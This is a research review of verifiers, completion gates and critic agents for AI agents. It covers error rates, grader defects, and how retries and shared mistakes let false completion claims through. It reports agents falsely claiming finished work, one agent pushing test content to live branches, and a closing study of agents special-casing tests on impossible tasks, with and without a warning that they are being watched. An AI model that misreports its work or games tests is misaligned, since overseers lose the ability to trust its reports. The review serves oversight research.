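For the two models with billing records, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the gate raised spending on model calls by 5% to 17%. The increase was probably larger for some of the other five models, because 15 of their 19 failed first attempts in the ordinary runs required a restart. The two billed models had ten failed first attempts in those runs, and nine needed only another reading, which involves no model call. In a separate test, the verifier itself used only about 0.2 seconds of processor time per task per minute.

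### How much of the result comes from the gate

The absence of contradicted claims was nearly guaranteed, because the gate released a claim only after a reading had met the condition, and the later readings tested the same condition. A contradiction could arise only if the file disappeared or changed size afterwards, or if a deleted file came back. The 95% upper bound of 3.4% on contradicted copying claims therefore mostly reflects how stable the storage was. Measuring the verifier's accuracy would have required a different test, such as comparing the contents of the two files.

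The completion rates aren't a fair comparison either. All 56 ordinary copying runs with the gate ended with the file in place, compared with 33 that met the deadline without it. But the gated runs could continue for up to about two minutes and include a second or third attempt, and some restarts gave the agent an identifier it had previously got wrong. The study had no group with the same extra time and information but no gate, and such a group might have completed many of the same tasks.

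Other users shared the service, which could also have caused differences between the two sets of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 met the deadline in five of eight ordinary copying runs without the gate, and in none of eight with it. The verifier couldn't have affected those first attempts. Seven of the eight copies needed only another reading, so the service may have been slower that day, or the model may have issued its commands later.

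The smaller experiment mentioned earlier helps to separate the effect of information from the effect of gating. When a longer prompt stated the condition, failures fell from 23 to 8. Copies aimed at the wrong target fell from 10 to 0, and runs with no copy command fell from 11 to 5. With the longer prompt, 48 copies arrived by the deadline, compared with 27 on the first attempt under the gate. For someone who mainly wants the files copied on time, better instructions look more useful than a gate.

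They don't replace the gate, though, since the agents still reported six of the eight remaining failures as complete. A gate with the right condition would have withheld all six reports. This reason for using the gate doesn't depend on extra time, the state of the service or the number of recoveries.

Holding a claim until a live check passes works only if the check tests the right condition. The gate that Yang and colleagues built for desktop tasks inspects the live machine, but it has to infer what to check from the user's instruction. It passed 68 of 76 imperfect results and rejected only one of 29 correct ones. It detected missing or misplaced files fairly well, but it often misread the task or its sources in the same way as the agent and so arrived at the same wrong value. The full success rate was 26.9% with the gate and 23.1% without it, a difference of about four tasks out of 108,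 which could easily be chance.

An operator can write a template condition for copying a file, but many requests are less regular. Orzechowski and colleagues had a model derive the condition from the user's request, and the model's conditions matched the operator's for all 112 goals. Those goals came from two templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would handle requests in users' own words.

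### Checking a program before anyone reuses it

*PreAct* (Bojie Li, 2026) compares results with the gate on and off, which the storage study does not do, though it uses a different kind of gate and measures a different outcome. After an agent completes a task on a phone, desktop or website, the software turns its actions into a program that can repeat the task without calling a model at each step. Such a program can run to its last step and report success without completing the task. One filled in the form for a new contact and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared in the phone. If the system keeps that program, the same false claim can recur each time someone asks for a new contact.

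With the check on, the system resets the environment, runs the new program from the start, and runs the benchmark's grader to test whether the task is done. It saves the program only if the program finishes without an error and the grader passes the result. With the check off, it saves every program. Bojie Li ran each set of tasks twice and counted how many were solved each time. The table gives the averages.

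| Tasks | Check on: first run, second run | Check off: first run, second run | Published gain from the check | Difference in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (15 tasks) | 9.8, 11.0 | 11.0, 9.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Desktop (6 tasks) | 5.0, 5.2 | 5.2, 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Web (12 tasks) | 6.0, 2.0 | 5.75, 0 | 1.75 | 2.0 |

The published gain is the change in score from the first run to the second with the check, minus the same change without it. This is misleading for the phone tasks. The store of programs was empty when the first run began, so the check should have had little or no effect on that run's score, yet the groups differed by 1.2 tasks. The published figure counts this gap as part of the check's benefit. Comparing the second runs directly gives a smaller gain of 1.4 tasks, and the group with the check did better in all five repetitions.

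This experiment is better evidence of cause than the storage study, because the agent, the tasks and the number of runs stayed the same and only the check changed. But the check used the same grader that scored the runs, so the experiment shows the value of a nearly ideal verifier. The task sets were also small.

On the web tasks, being able to fall back on the agent seems to have mattered more than the check. The check rejected about 83% of the programs, apparently with good reason, since all 48 replays of unchecked programs failed. But this left the system with almost nothing to run, and its score fell from 6.0 tasks to 2.0. When Bojie Li let the agent start afresh after a rejection, the second-run score rose to 6.25. A rival system that saves actions without any check, but calls the agent when a replay fails, also scored 6.25.

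The check also performs the task again, which took a median of 76 seconds on the phone, compared with 47 seconds for the agent's original run. Repeating the task is safe in a benchmark that resets the phone each time, but repeating a real payment or email would create the kind of duplicate that Jiapeng Li counted. The storage gate avoids this problem because it only reads data, but it works only if a stored value shows whether the task is done.

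## Verifiers that send the agent back to work

The storage gate that Orzechowski and colleagues tested could restart an agent after its first attempt failed. Other systems give the agent a critic's findings to work from.

Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which a coding agent had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that both versions produced identical files. The agent stopped when its program passed the agent's own tests. A second model, the critic, then started in a fresh context and ran both programs on a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version left out, and the extra character broke the file format. The critic reported this to the agent, which reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the hidden grader. The same model failed the task in a run without a critic.

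The critic found a real error, but the loop also gave the agent another attempt, and the agent might have found the error then without help. Researchers can credit the success to the critic's findings only if they know what the agent would have achieved on the extra attempt without those findings.

### Findings compared with a fixed message

Zhang and colleagues come close to making this comparison. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 real issues in open-source software from SWE-bench Verified, with three trials per model and task. Without any added verification, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

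In the four designs with independent review, the critic (always Qwen3.7-Plus) listed the task's requirements and tested each one in the agent's live workspace without editing the work. If the critic approved, the run ended. If it objected, the agent received a list of unmet requirements and revised its work. The system then accepted the revision without another review.

Three other designs rejected the agent's work without a critic. The first time the agent stopped, the software sent a fixed message stating that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete" and telling the agent to keep working. The appendix shows that no such pass took place. The software sent the message whether the work was right or wrong, and accepted the agent's next stop. One version also sent the message if the agent was still working after 80% of the time limit.

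The table compares these designs with two milder ones that also gave the agent no new information about its work. Gains are in percentage points, and costs are multiples of the cost without added verification.

| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench Verified cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to test the work, in the system prompt | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
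| Request to recheck, with the early trigger | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Plain rejection (three versions) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Independent review (four versions) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The best review design beat the best plain-rejection design by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Each design had about 600 runs per benchmark, so chance could easily produce a 3-point gap between two designs. Averaging over all designs of each type is more reliable and avoids picking the luckiest one. On average, review gained 7.7 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 4.0 for plain rejection. On SWE-bench Verified, review gained 5.4 points and plain rejection 5.2.

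The near-tie on SWE-bench Verified depends on one model. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points with the four reviews, while plain rejection changed its score by between -2 and +3 points. The other six models gained an average of 6.0 points with plain rejection and 3.5 with review. Review did better with four of the seven models and plain rejection with three, so a critic's findings had no consistent advantage on this benchmark. On Terminal-Bench the findings probably did help, though plain rejection alone produced about half as large a gain as review.

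Review has a clearer advantage in avoiding unnecessary work. A plain rejection reopens every run when the agent stops, even if the work is correct. On Terminal-Bench, agents then took a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86% to 96% of the reopened runs. A critic that approves correct work lets the run end there. So the critic's verdict seems useful for deciding which runs to leave alone, even where review and rejection raise accuracy equally.

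The critic costs less than a quarter as much per output token as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the study's most expensive agents, but four times as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash, the cheapest. A more expensive critic would reduce the savings.

In one task, both methods led to the same repair. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. It wrongly assumed that the date always comes after the address, and without added verification it failed. In another run, the agent received the fixed rejection, ran 26 tests that all passed, and then tried a line with the date first, which exposed the mistake. In a third run, a critic tested such a line and sent the agent the failing example. The second and third runs both passed the grader. The agent could therefore find the error itself, but only after a rejection prompted it to keep testing.

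### Why another attempt helps some runs and damages others

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build on their own earlier code, suggests why sending an agent back to work can help. Few steps failed because the agent ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete without mentioning a failing check or missing requirement. An agent that stops early with a fault in its work still has time to find it, although these runs can't show how often it would.

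Making an agent continue is riskier when its work is already correct. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested five models on three coding benchmarks and found that a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run, depending on the setting, came after the first correct patch. The agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, but some later edits broke the fix. Blanket rejection gives agents more chances to break a correct fix.

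Checks can do damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that publishes files from two branches of a code repository. When asked to recheck its work, the agent pushed test content to the live branches and left it there. That run failed, while the run without the request passed. The critics have instructions to keep temporary tests outside the workspace, which should make such accidents less likely.

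An agent may also change correct work because someone tells it the work is wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured how often this happens with five Gemini models. On one set of patch reviews, mistaken criticism led the models to abandon a correct result in 9% to 28% of cases. On a small set of professional reports, the rate ranged from 0% for the newest model to 100% for one of the older ones.

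To prevent these reversals, Bui has the agent record its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the criticism. This almost eliminated the reversals in patch review. Writing the same record afterwards helped very little, which suggests that the agents had by then begun to discount their earlier checks.

A fixed rejection is the kind of criticism most likely to cause this problem, because it includes no failing case that the agent could test. Even so, all three rejection designs raised average accuracy on both benchmarks, so the agents must have fixed more results than they broke. The balance between fixed and broken results could be worse for agents that are right more often.

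Longer feedback is not necessarily better. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a critic that interrupted agents during their work. In one experiment, a short explanation written by the agent's own model replaced the critic's generic warning. This helped Qwen-3-8B slightly, though not enough to beat runs without any intervention, and made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse. The explanation drew on the task and the agent's own record, so it may have made the feedback longer without adding much evidence.

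Evidence from running the work can help, but a fresh start may work as well. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested small code models on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had failed, with the same output limit for each method. The models solved 26 cases when they saw their failed code with facts from the test run, 11 when generic bullet points replaced those facts, and 26 when they started afresh with no feedback. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the much larger models that Zhang and colleagues used.

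A verifier may not help if its evidence is incomplete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested gates that checked an agent's database changes in airline and retail conversations and could send rejected changes back to the agent for correction. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the gates did not significantly reduce this rate. In the conversations that Im traced, the summary given to the gates left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the gates rejected valid requests.

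### Letting the critic read the agent's account

Across the four reviews in Zhang and colleagues' study, the critic read either the full record of the run or only the agent's changes. It based its checks either on the task alone or on both the task and the agent's claims, which it tried to disprove.

| Critic receives | Checks start from | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
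| Changes only | The agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Changes only | The task | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Changes and full record | The agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Changes and full record | The task | 9.5 | 3.9 |

The design that did best on Terminal-Bench did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The 5.9 figure was measured against a different baseline from the others. Against the common baseline it would be 7.6, which narrows the spread further.

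On a third benchmark, with 18 visual and interactive tasks such as games and 3D scenes, critics that saw less did better. Human raters compared each reviewed result with one produced without added verification, and weren't told which was which. When the critic received only the changes, the reviewed version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 13.2 when the critic received the full record. When critics also had to look at the rendered result, the margins were 23.8 points with only the changes and 21.6 with the full record.

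Qwen3.8-Max inflates all four averages because its margins are 71 to 92 points. Without that model, the averages range from about 4 to 13 points, and critics that saw only the changes still did better. The researchers did not test plain rejection on these tasks, so it is unclear from the ratings how much the critic's findings added to the effect of the extra attempt.

Reading the agent's record did not consistently help the critics, and it raised their cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. It did no consistent harm either, even though confident wording can mislead judges that read transcripts. These critics could run the work themselves and had instructions not to treat the agent's claims as true. A critic without those instructions might be easier to mislead.

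Anthropic had to revise an evaluator agent's prompt several times before the agent was sceptical enough to judge work reasonably. Its engineering account from March 2026 describes a system in which one Claude agent builds a web application and another clicks through it as a user would. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, but then concluded that the faults were minor and approved the application.

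Anthropic compared the system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input, while the system's game was playable. But the system cost over 20 times as much and had a planning agent that expanded the specification, so comparing one build of each gives only weak evidence of the evaluator's effect. Anthropic later concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost only for tasks that the builder couldn't do reliably alone.

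### More critics and more rounds

On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more reviews help, using a critic that saw only the changes and started from the agent's claims. When there were several critics, each reviewed the same version of the work separately, and an objection from any of them sent the work back to the agent. When there were several rounds, the critic could review the work again after each revision.

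| Setting | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Each extra round of review gives the agent both more information and another attempt, so, as with a single review, it is unclear which produces the benefit. The effect of extra critics is easier to interpret because the agent gets at most one revision however many critics there are. Using four critics instead of one added 3.1 points. However, the system sends work back if any critic objects, so the extra critics probably reopened more runs as well as giving the agent better findings.

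A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. The drop is a difference of about two runs, so it may not reflect any real harm.

### Accuracy and false claims

Zhang and colleagues mainly report accuracy and cost, not the number of false completion claims. With the most successful review, failures on Terminal-Bench fell from 45% to 35% of runs, which left fewer occasions for a false claim. But the agents may have claimed completion in just as large a share of the remaining failures. Even a lower share wouldn't be conclusive, since the automatic retries that Bai and colleagues tested lowered it without improving success.

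A single review also can't stop every false claim, because the system accepts the agent's revision without checking whether the critic's objection still applies. If the revision doesn't fix the problem, the user receives a false report even though the critic was right.

Sometimes the agent never makes a second report. In one run, GLM-5.2 had to write code that lets unfinished jobs clean up after a cancellation. The critic confirmed that the clean-up didn't finish, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent completed a repair. The task still failed, and the review may at most have prevented a false final claim.

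### A gate that sees only the task and the machine

StateAct's finish gate, from Yang and colleagues, rechecks the work after each revision, still without seeing the agent's account of it. The gate can run commands and read files, but the software blocks it from using the file editor. It must find the result in the location the user named, so a correct copy in another file doesn't count.

In one task, the agent had to record the status of 40 sales leads. The gate worked out all 40 statuses from the source documents and rejected one of the agent's entries because it was based on an outdated record. The agent found a newer email, corrected the entry and passed the next check.

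Most errors got through, however. The table compares the gate's final verdicts with the grader's results on all 108 tasks.

| Gate's final verdict | Full success | Imperfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Agent never tried to finish | 0 | 3 |

These verdicts came after any revisions, so they leave out errors that the gate caught and the agent then fixed. The gate sent back 28 tasks at least once, and six of them ended in full success. If all nine final rejections were among those 28, the gate first rejected and later accepted another 13 or 14 results that the grader still scored as imperfect.

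Yang and colleagues concluded that checking the result's structure, such as whether a file exists in the right place, could have caught only 14 of the 68 wrongly accepted results. In most of the others, the gate made the same mistake as the agent about a value or the task.

There were 29 full successes with the gate and 25 without it, a small gain that is consistent with the six successes after a retry. The average score with partial credit was also higher with the gate, at 61.6% against 57.5%. But this ablation did not include a plain rejection for comparison, so some of the six agents might have fixed their work after any message that told them to continue.

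The counts also allow a rough estimate of false claims, if any result short of a full score is treated as unfinished. With the gate, 68 of the 96 accepted claims were false (71%). Without it, 80 of 105 claims would have been false (76%), assuming three agents again never tried to finish. The gate therefore made claims only slightly more reliable, although many of the imperfect results earned substantial partial credit.

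*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of a gate that worked. An agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three annual conferences over seven years. It claimed completion when only eight were filled. The verifier rejected the claim and kept the task open, then accepted the work once the agent had filled all 21.

This run illustrates how a rejected claim can lead to finished work, but a single run can't show the average effect. In the comparison run without this system, the agent left many cells blank and ran out of steps, so there may have been no false claim to prevent. With Qwen3.5-27B, the full system raised the success rate on a desktop benchmark from 31.6% to 62.2%, but the verifier may account for only part of that gain because the system also includes structured planning, memory and extra tools.

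Wu and colleagues tested the verifier separately on 354 finished runs. It accepted 81% of the correct results, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. The published scores imply that just over a quarter of the results each verifier accepted were wrong. Access to files and application data therefore helped the verifier reject fewer correct results, but the results it accepted were no more likely to be correct.

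## How errors in verifiers and graders distort the results

The number of false completion claims that get past a verifier depends not only on the verifier's error rates but also on how often the agent is wrong, how many attempts the agent gets, and whether the two make the same mistakes.

### What gets past a gate

Let p be the share of submitted work that is wrong, α the verifier's false-acceptance rate and β its false-rejection rate. Then:

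- wrong work that gets through makes up p × α of all submissions;
- correct work that gets through makes up (1 − p) × (1 − β);
- the share of accepted work that is wrong is pα / [pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)].

In Zhang, Xu and Chen's retail runs, for example, p × α was about 0.60 × 0.35, which gives their 21% of false passes.

The earlier example had 1,000 runs, with 800 true completion claims and 90 false ones. Suppose a gate accepts 20% of the false claims and rejects 10% of the true ones.

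| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the gate | 800 | 90 | 890 |
| Accepted | 720 | 18 | 738 |
| Rejected | 80 | 72 | 152 |

The gate cuts false claims from 9% to 1.8% of all runs, and from about 10% to 2.4% of the claims that users see. But more than half of its rejections are of correct work, even though it is twice as likely to misjudge a false claim as a true one, because true claims far outnumber false ones.

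With a weaker agent, a much larger share of the claims that the same gate accepts would be false. If half of the 890 claims were false, 18% of the accepted ones would be false.

### More attempts, more chances to pass

Sending rejected work back for another attempt gives the agent more chances to get a wrong result accepted. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the basic formula. If every attempt is wrong and each has an independent chance α of being accepted, the chance that at least one of m attempts passes is 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α at 10% and four attempts, that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the agent in the worked example could never complete the 90 tasks it falsely claims to have done, a verifier with this error rate would accept about 9 false claims after one attempt each, and about 31 after four.

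The 34% figure assumes that the verifier's mistakes on the four attempts are unrelated. If the verifier is a fixed program and the agent resubmits the same wrong file, the verdict is the same each time, and the chance of acceptance stays at 10%. The chance can also exceed 34% if the agent learns from each rejection what the verifier tests. If the chance of acceptance rose from 10% on the first attempt to 20%, 30% and 40% on the next three, the chance of acceptance within four attempts would be 70%.

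Bhardwaj and colleagues think this kind of learning is the most likely way for the simple formula to fail, but they don't yet have enough data to measure it. They also point out that two systems with the same agent and gate can deliver work of very different quality if one allows a single attempt and the other ten. A published reliability figure needs to include the number of attempts.

### Verifiers that repeat the agent's mistake

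The α in these formulas has to be the verifier's acceptance rate for the mistakes this particular agent makes. A verifier that catches most errors in general may still accept most of an agent's errors if it misreads tasks the same way the agent does. The finish gate that Yang and colleagues tested on desktop tasks often misread them the same way as the agent.

The most direct measurements come from a different setting, questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight vision models answer questions from five datasets and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

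That could mean that the models accept almost anything, so the researchers also had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without naming the source. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

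Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. In a five-round loop in which the model revised its answer after each verdict, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted at the end. At most 6% had become correct.

A more specific check helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had the model name the smallest visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival answer. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that feature without knowing either answer. The check overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct acceptances.

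These percentages are not good estimates for agents that operate software. The models were fairly small. The verifier also had only the image that had misled it, while a verifier for an airline agent can look up the refund. Even without new evidence, same-model checking can work much better, as it did in the robot study by Bai and colleagues.

### When a second verifier adds little

The benefit of adding more checks depends on whether they fail on different cases. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VSTRESS* with synthetic checks that were each wrong 35% of the time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of incorrect items rejected. When the errors were independent, a majority vote of five checks raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77. In a related test, the gain shrank from 0.11 to zero as the errors became fully shared,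 although five checks still used five times the resources of one.

Hu and colleagues also estimated how much information a second verifier adds to the first. The gain was 0.013 for a repeat call to the same model, 0.046 for a variant from the same family and 0.091 for a model from another family. With five real verifiers, balanced accuracy was 0.80 when their errors had little in common and 0.72 when the errors had a common cause. The synthetic test is clearer evidence that shared errors lower accuracy, because it kept each check's error rate fixed, while the real verifiers may have differed in other ways too.

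Some systems accept work only if every verifier passes it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a verifier under this rule can never increase false acceptances or reduce false rejections, however poor the new verifier is. This is because any work accepted with the new verifier would also have been accepted without it.

How much a second verifier helps depends on how often it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong work and reject 10% of right work, and work passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, together they accept only 4% of wrong work but reject 19% of right work. If their errors always coincide, the rates stay at 20% and 10%, and the second verifier adds cost without improving the results.

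### What a gate the agent can't edit guarantees

An agent that can edit its verifier can get a false claim accepted without having to deceive it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore describe a system in which the agent can't write to the verifier's code or reference data, and the verifier doesn't read the agent's account of its work. They prove that whenever this system reports a run as done, its log contains a passing verdict from the verifier for every step.

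The proof traces the program's paths. Only one line can return "done", and the program reaches it only if the gate has passed the work and the log has recorded the verdict. No condition on that path uses the agent's statement, so a false completion claim can't by itself close a task.

The theorem doesn't show that the gate was right to pass the work. One gate in the researchers' catalogue checked accounts by testing whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting every transaction, because an empty ledger balances. The agent's instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions. The theorem also allows the same model to write both the work and the gate, in which case the gate may miss the same errors the model missed in the work.

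The false-acceptance rate therefore has to be measured. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged correct files in known ways and counted how many the gates accepted. This and a second set of tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. After repairs, the gates accepted none of the 171 mechanically damaged files.

That zero was misleading because the tests used the same kinds of damage that had guided the repairs. Those tests destroyed whole files. The researchers then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that removed a file's content but kept its structure. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23%, 95% interval 14% to 35%), including three legal documents that had all the required headings but no text beneath them.

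The first count showed the gate was wrong in 21 of 67 cases, but in seven of those the gate was right and the test's label was wrong. For example, emptying the functions in a test file was labeled a violation of a rule against fixed delays, even though it removed the delays too.

### How often generated verifiers are wrong

Writing a verifier by hand for every task takes a lot of work, so researchers have tested whether models can do it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked them to write a program that would judge any solution. It then ran each program on hidden examples of valid and invalid work, 4,993 in total.

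A model's score is the percentage of valid solutions its programs accept plus the percentage of invalid ones they reject, minus 100. A program that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. Their programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest in this comparison, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. At those rates, a gate in the worked example would accept only about 5 of the 90 false claims, but it would also reject 261 of the 800 true ones, so three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

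In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, a program allowed only the tools on a list, and the list omitted a harmless query that the task permitted. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all.

Running a grading program on a known correct solution would reveal whether it wrongly rejects correct work, but the agents had only solutions they wrote themselves. In the cases Yin and colleagues examined closely, some agents never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the program anyway. Others tested the program only on solutions that shared its mistaken assumption. For example, two programs for grading a software repair wrongly prohibited edits in one folder, but the test solutions passed because they edited files elsewhere.

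The high rejection rates for invalid work also call for some caution, because Yin and colleagues constructed the wrong solutions, for example by leaving out a step or faking a sign of success. Wrong answers that an agent produces after a sincere misreading may be harder to detect, as the desktop study suggests.

### Errors in the graders

Benchmark graders are also verifiers, and studies in this field mostly treat their verdicts as correct. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their 267 tasks because of confirmed defects in the benchmarks' materials. The dropped tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Several studies of false claims and of reviewers also use Terminal-Bench, though the defect may not affect every version.

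*Veritas* includes an audit of graders that counts a defect only if running the real grader confirmed it.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a reference fix with one block of changes removed |
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 tasks accept a slightly wrong run; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
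| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks receive a different verdict when the judge scores the same answer twice |

For Agents' Last Exam, one model looked for faults in the graders' code, and a second model tried to refute its findings. The count of tasks with faulty graders rises from 27 to 62 if it includes findings that survived this check but could not be confirmed by running the grader. Among all the surviving findings, 91 were faults that made a grader too lenient and 29 were faults that made it too strict. The grader for one data-processing task gave full marks even if the agent had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

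The tau2-bench result affects the customer-service comparison because an agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 of the airline tasks. If that agent falsely told a customer it had changed a booking, the grader would still count the run as a success. Advani looked for false claims only among failed runs and would have missed this one. This error would make the airline rate too low, whereas the answer-key errors that Cao and others found probably make it too high. *Veritas* audited a later version of the benchmark, so the size of the effect on Advani's figures is unknown.

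On web tasks, the choice of grader can nearly double the apparent success rate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which writes a list of requirements for each task and checks each one against the most relevant screenshots. The checks that three web benchmarks normally use accepted between 23% and 72% of the runs that the Universal Verifier judged to be failures. The small agent Fara-7B succeeded in 74.6% of its WebVoyager runs according to the benchmark's own check and in 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

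The lower figure is also inaccurate. On two sets of runs with human labels, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% and 8% of the failures but rejected 32% and 31% of the successes. If it made errors at those rates on WebVoyager, the agent's true success rate would be about 49% to 55%. The benchmark's check would still be accepting far too many failures, but roughly a third to nearly half of the gap between the two figures would come from the Universal Verifier being too strict.

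Human annotators also make mistakes. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had missed. Some annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation, much as confident wording misleads model judges.

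### What grader errors do to a measured effect

Suppose a grader correctly labels the 90 false claims in the worked example but mislabels another 30 false claims as true. A gate rejects 80% of the 90, but it makes the same error as the grader on the other 30 and accepts them all.

| | Without the gate | With the gate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that the grader detects | 90 | 18 | 80% |
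| False claims that the grader misses | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| All false claims | 120 | 48 | 60% |

A study that relied on this grader would report that the gate removed 80% of false claims, when it actually removed 60%. The gate also raises the share of false claims that the grader misses from 25% to 62.5% (30 of the 48 that remain), because it filters out the ones that are easy to detect. The storage experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues is the extreme case, since the gate and the reference check used the same condition.

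Grader errors unrelated to the gate usually have the opposite effect, making the fall in wrong claims look smaller than it is. If the grader accepts a share *a* of wrong work and rejects a share *b* of correct work, both with and without the gate, then a true fall of *d* percentage points in the share of wrong claims appears as *d* × (1 − *a* − *b*). With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, a true fall of 10 points would appear as 7.

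An overly strict grader counts true claims as false, which makes the agent look less honest than it is and can make a good verifier look lenient, as in the desktop tests of *VeriCUA*. A lenient grader can make a good verifier look too strict, because when the verifier rejects wrong work that the grader accepts, this counts as a false rejection. This is likely to matter for generated verifiers because, according to *Veritas*, they err mainly by rejecting correct work, while official graders more often accept wrong work.

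Researchers can find many of these errors by examining cases where the verifier and the grader disagree, as Yin and colleagues did when they checked their labels against the benchmarks' graders. This method misses cases where both accept the same wrong result, and those cases make a gate look better than it is.

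## What an experiment must control to show cause

Suppose a company adds a verifier to its agent, and a perfect grader shows that false completion claims have fallen from 9% of runs to 6%. The verifier could have produced that fall in at least five ways:

- It withheld some false claims, so the agent made as many as before but fewer reached the user.
- Its findings led the agent to repair the work.
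- It gave the agent another attempt or more time, and the agent fixed the error without needing the findings.
- It revealed what counted as success, such as a deadline or file location that the request had left out.
- The agent reported more carefully because it expected a check.

The cause matters because, if the agent only needed more time or a clearer request, the company could provide those without paying for a verifier.

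The evidence is cleanest for the first route and weakest for the fifth. For the first, Zhang, Xu and Chen ran their retail verifier only after each conversation had ended, and its rejections accounted for nearly all of the difference between runs with and without it.

### Does an agent report differently when it expects a check?

No published experiment appears to have used solvable tasks, randomly varied whether agents were told their work would be checked, and then counted false completion claims. The closest experiments measure cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

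In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. Code that follows the specification fails that test, so an agent can pass it only by cheating, usually with a special case for that input. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 problems several times, each time adding a different sentence to its instructions.

| Meaning of the added sentence | Problems on which the agent cheated |
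|---|---|
| None added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The most effective of the four sentences doesn't mention an observer. The other three may therefore have worked by reminding the agent of a rule rather than by making it expect to be caught, and Ghosh says the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

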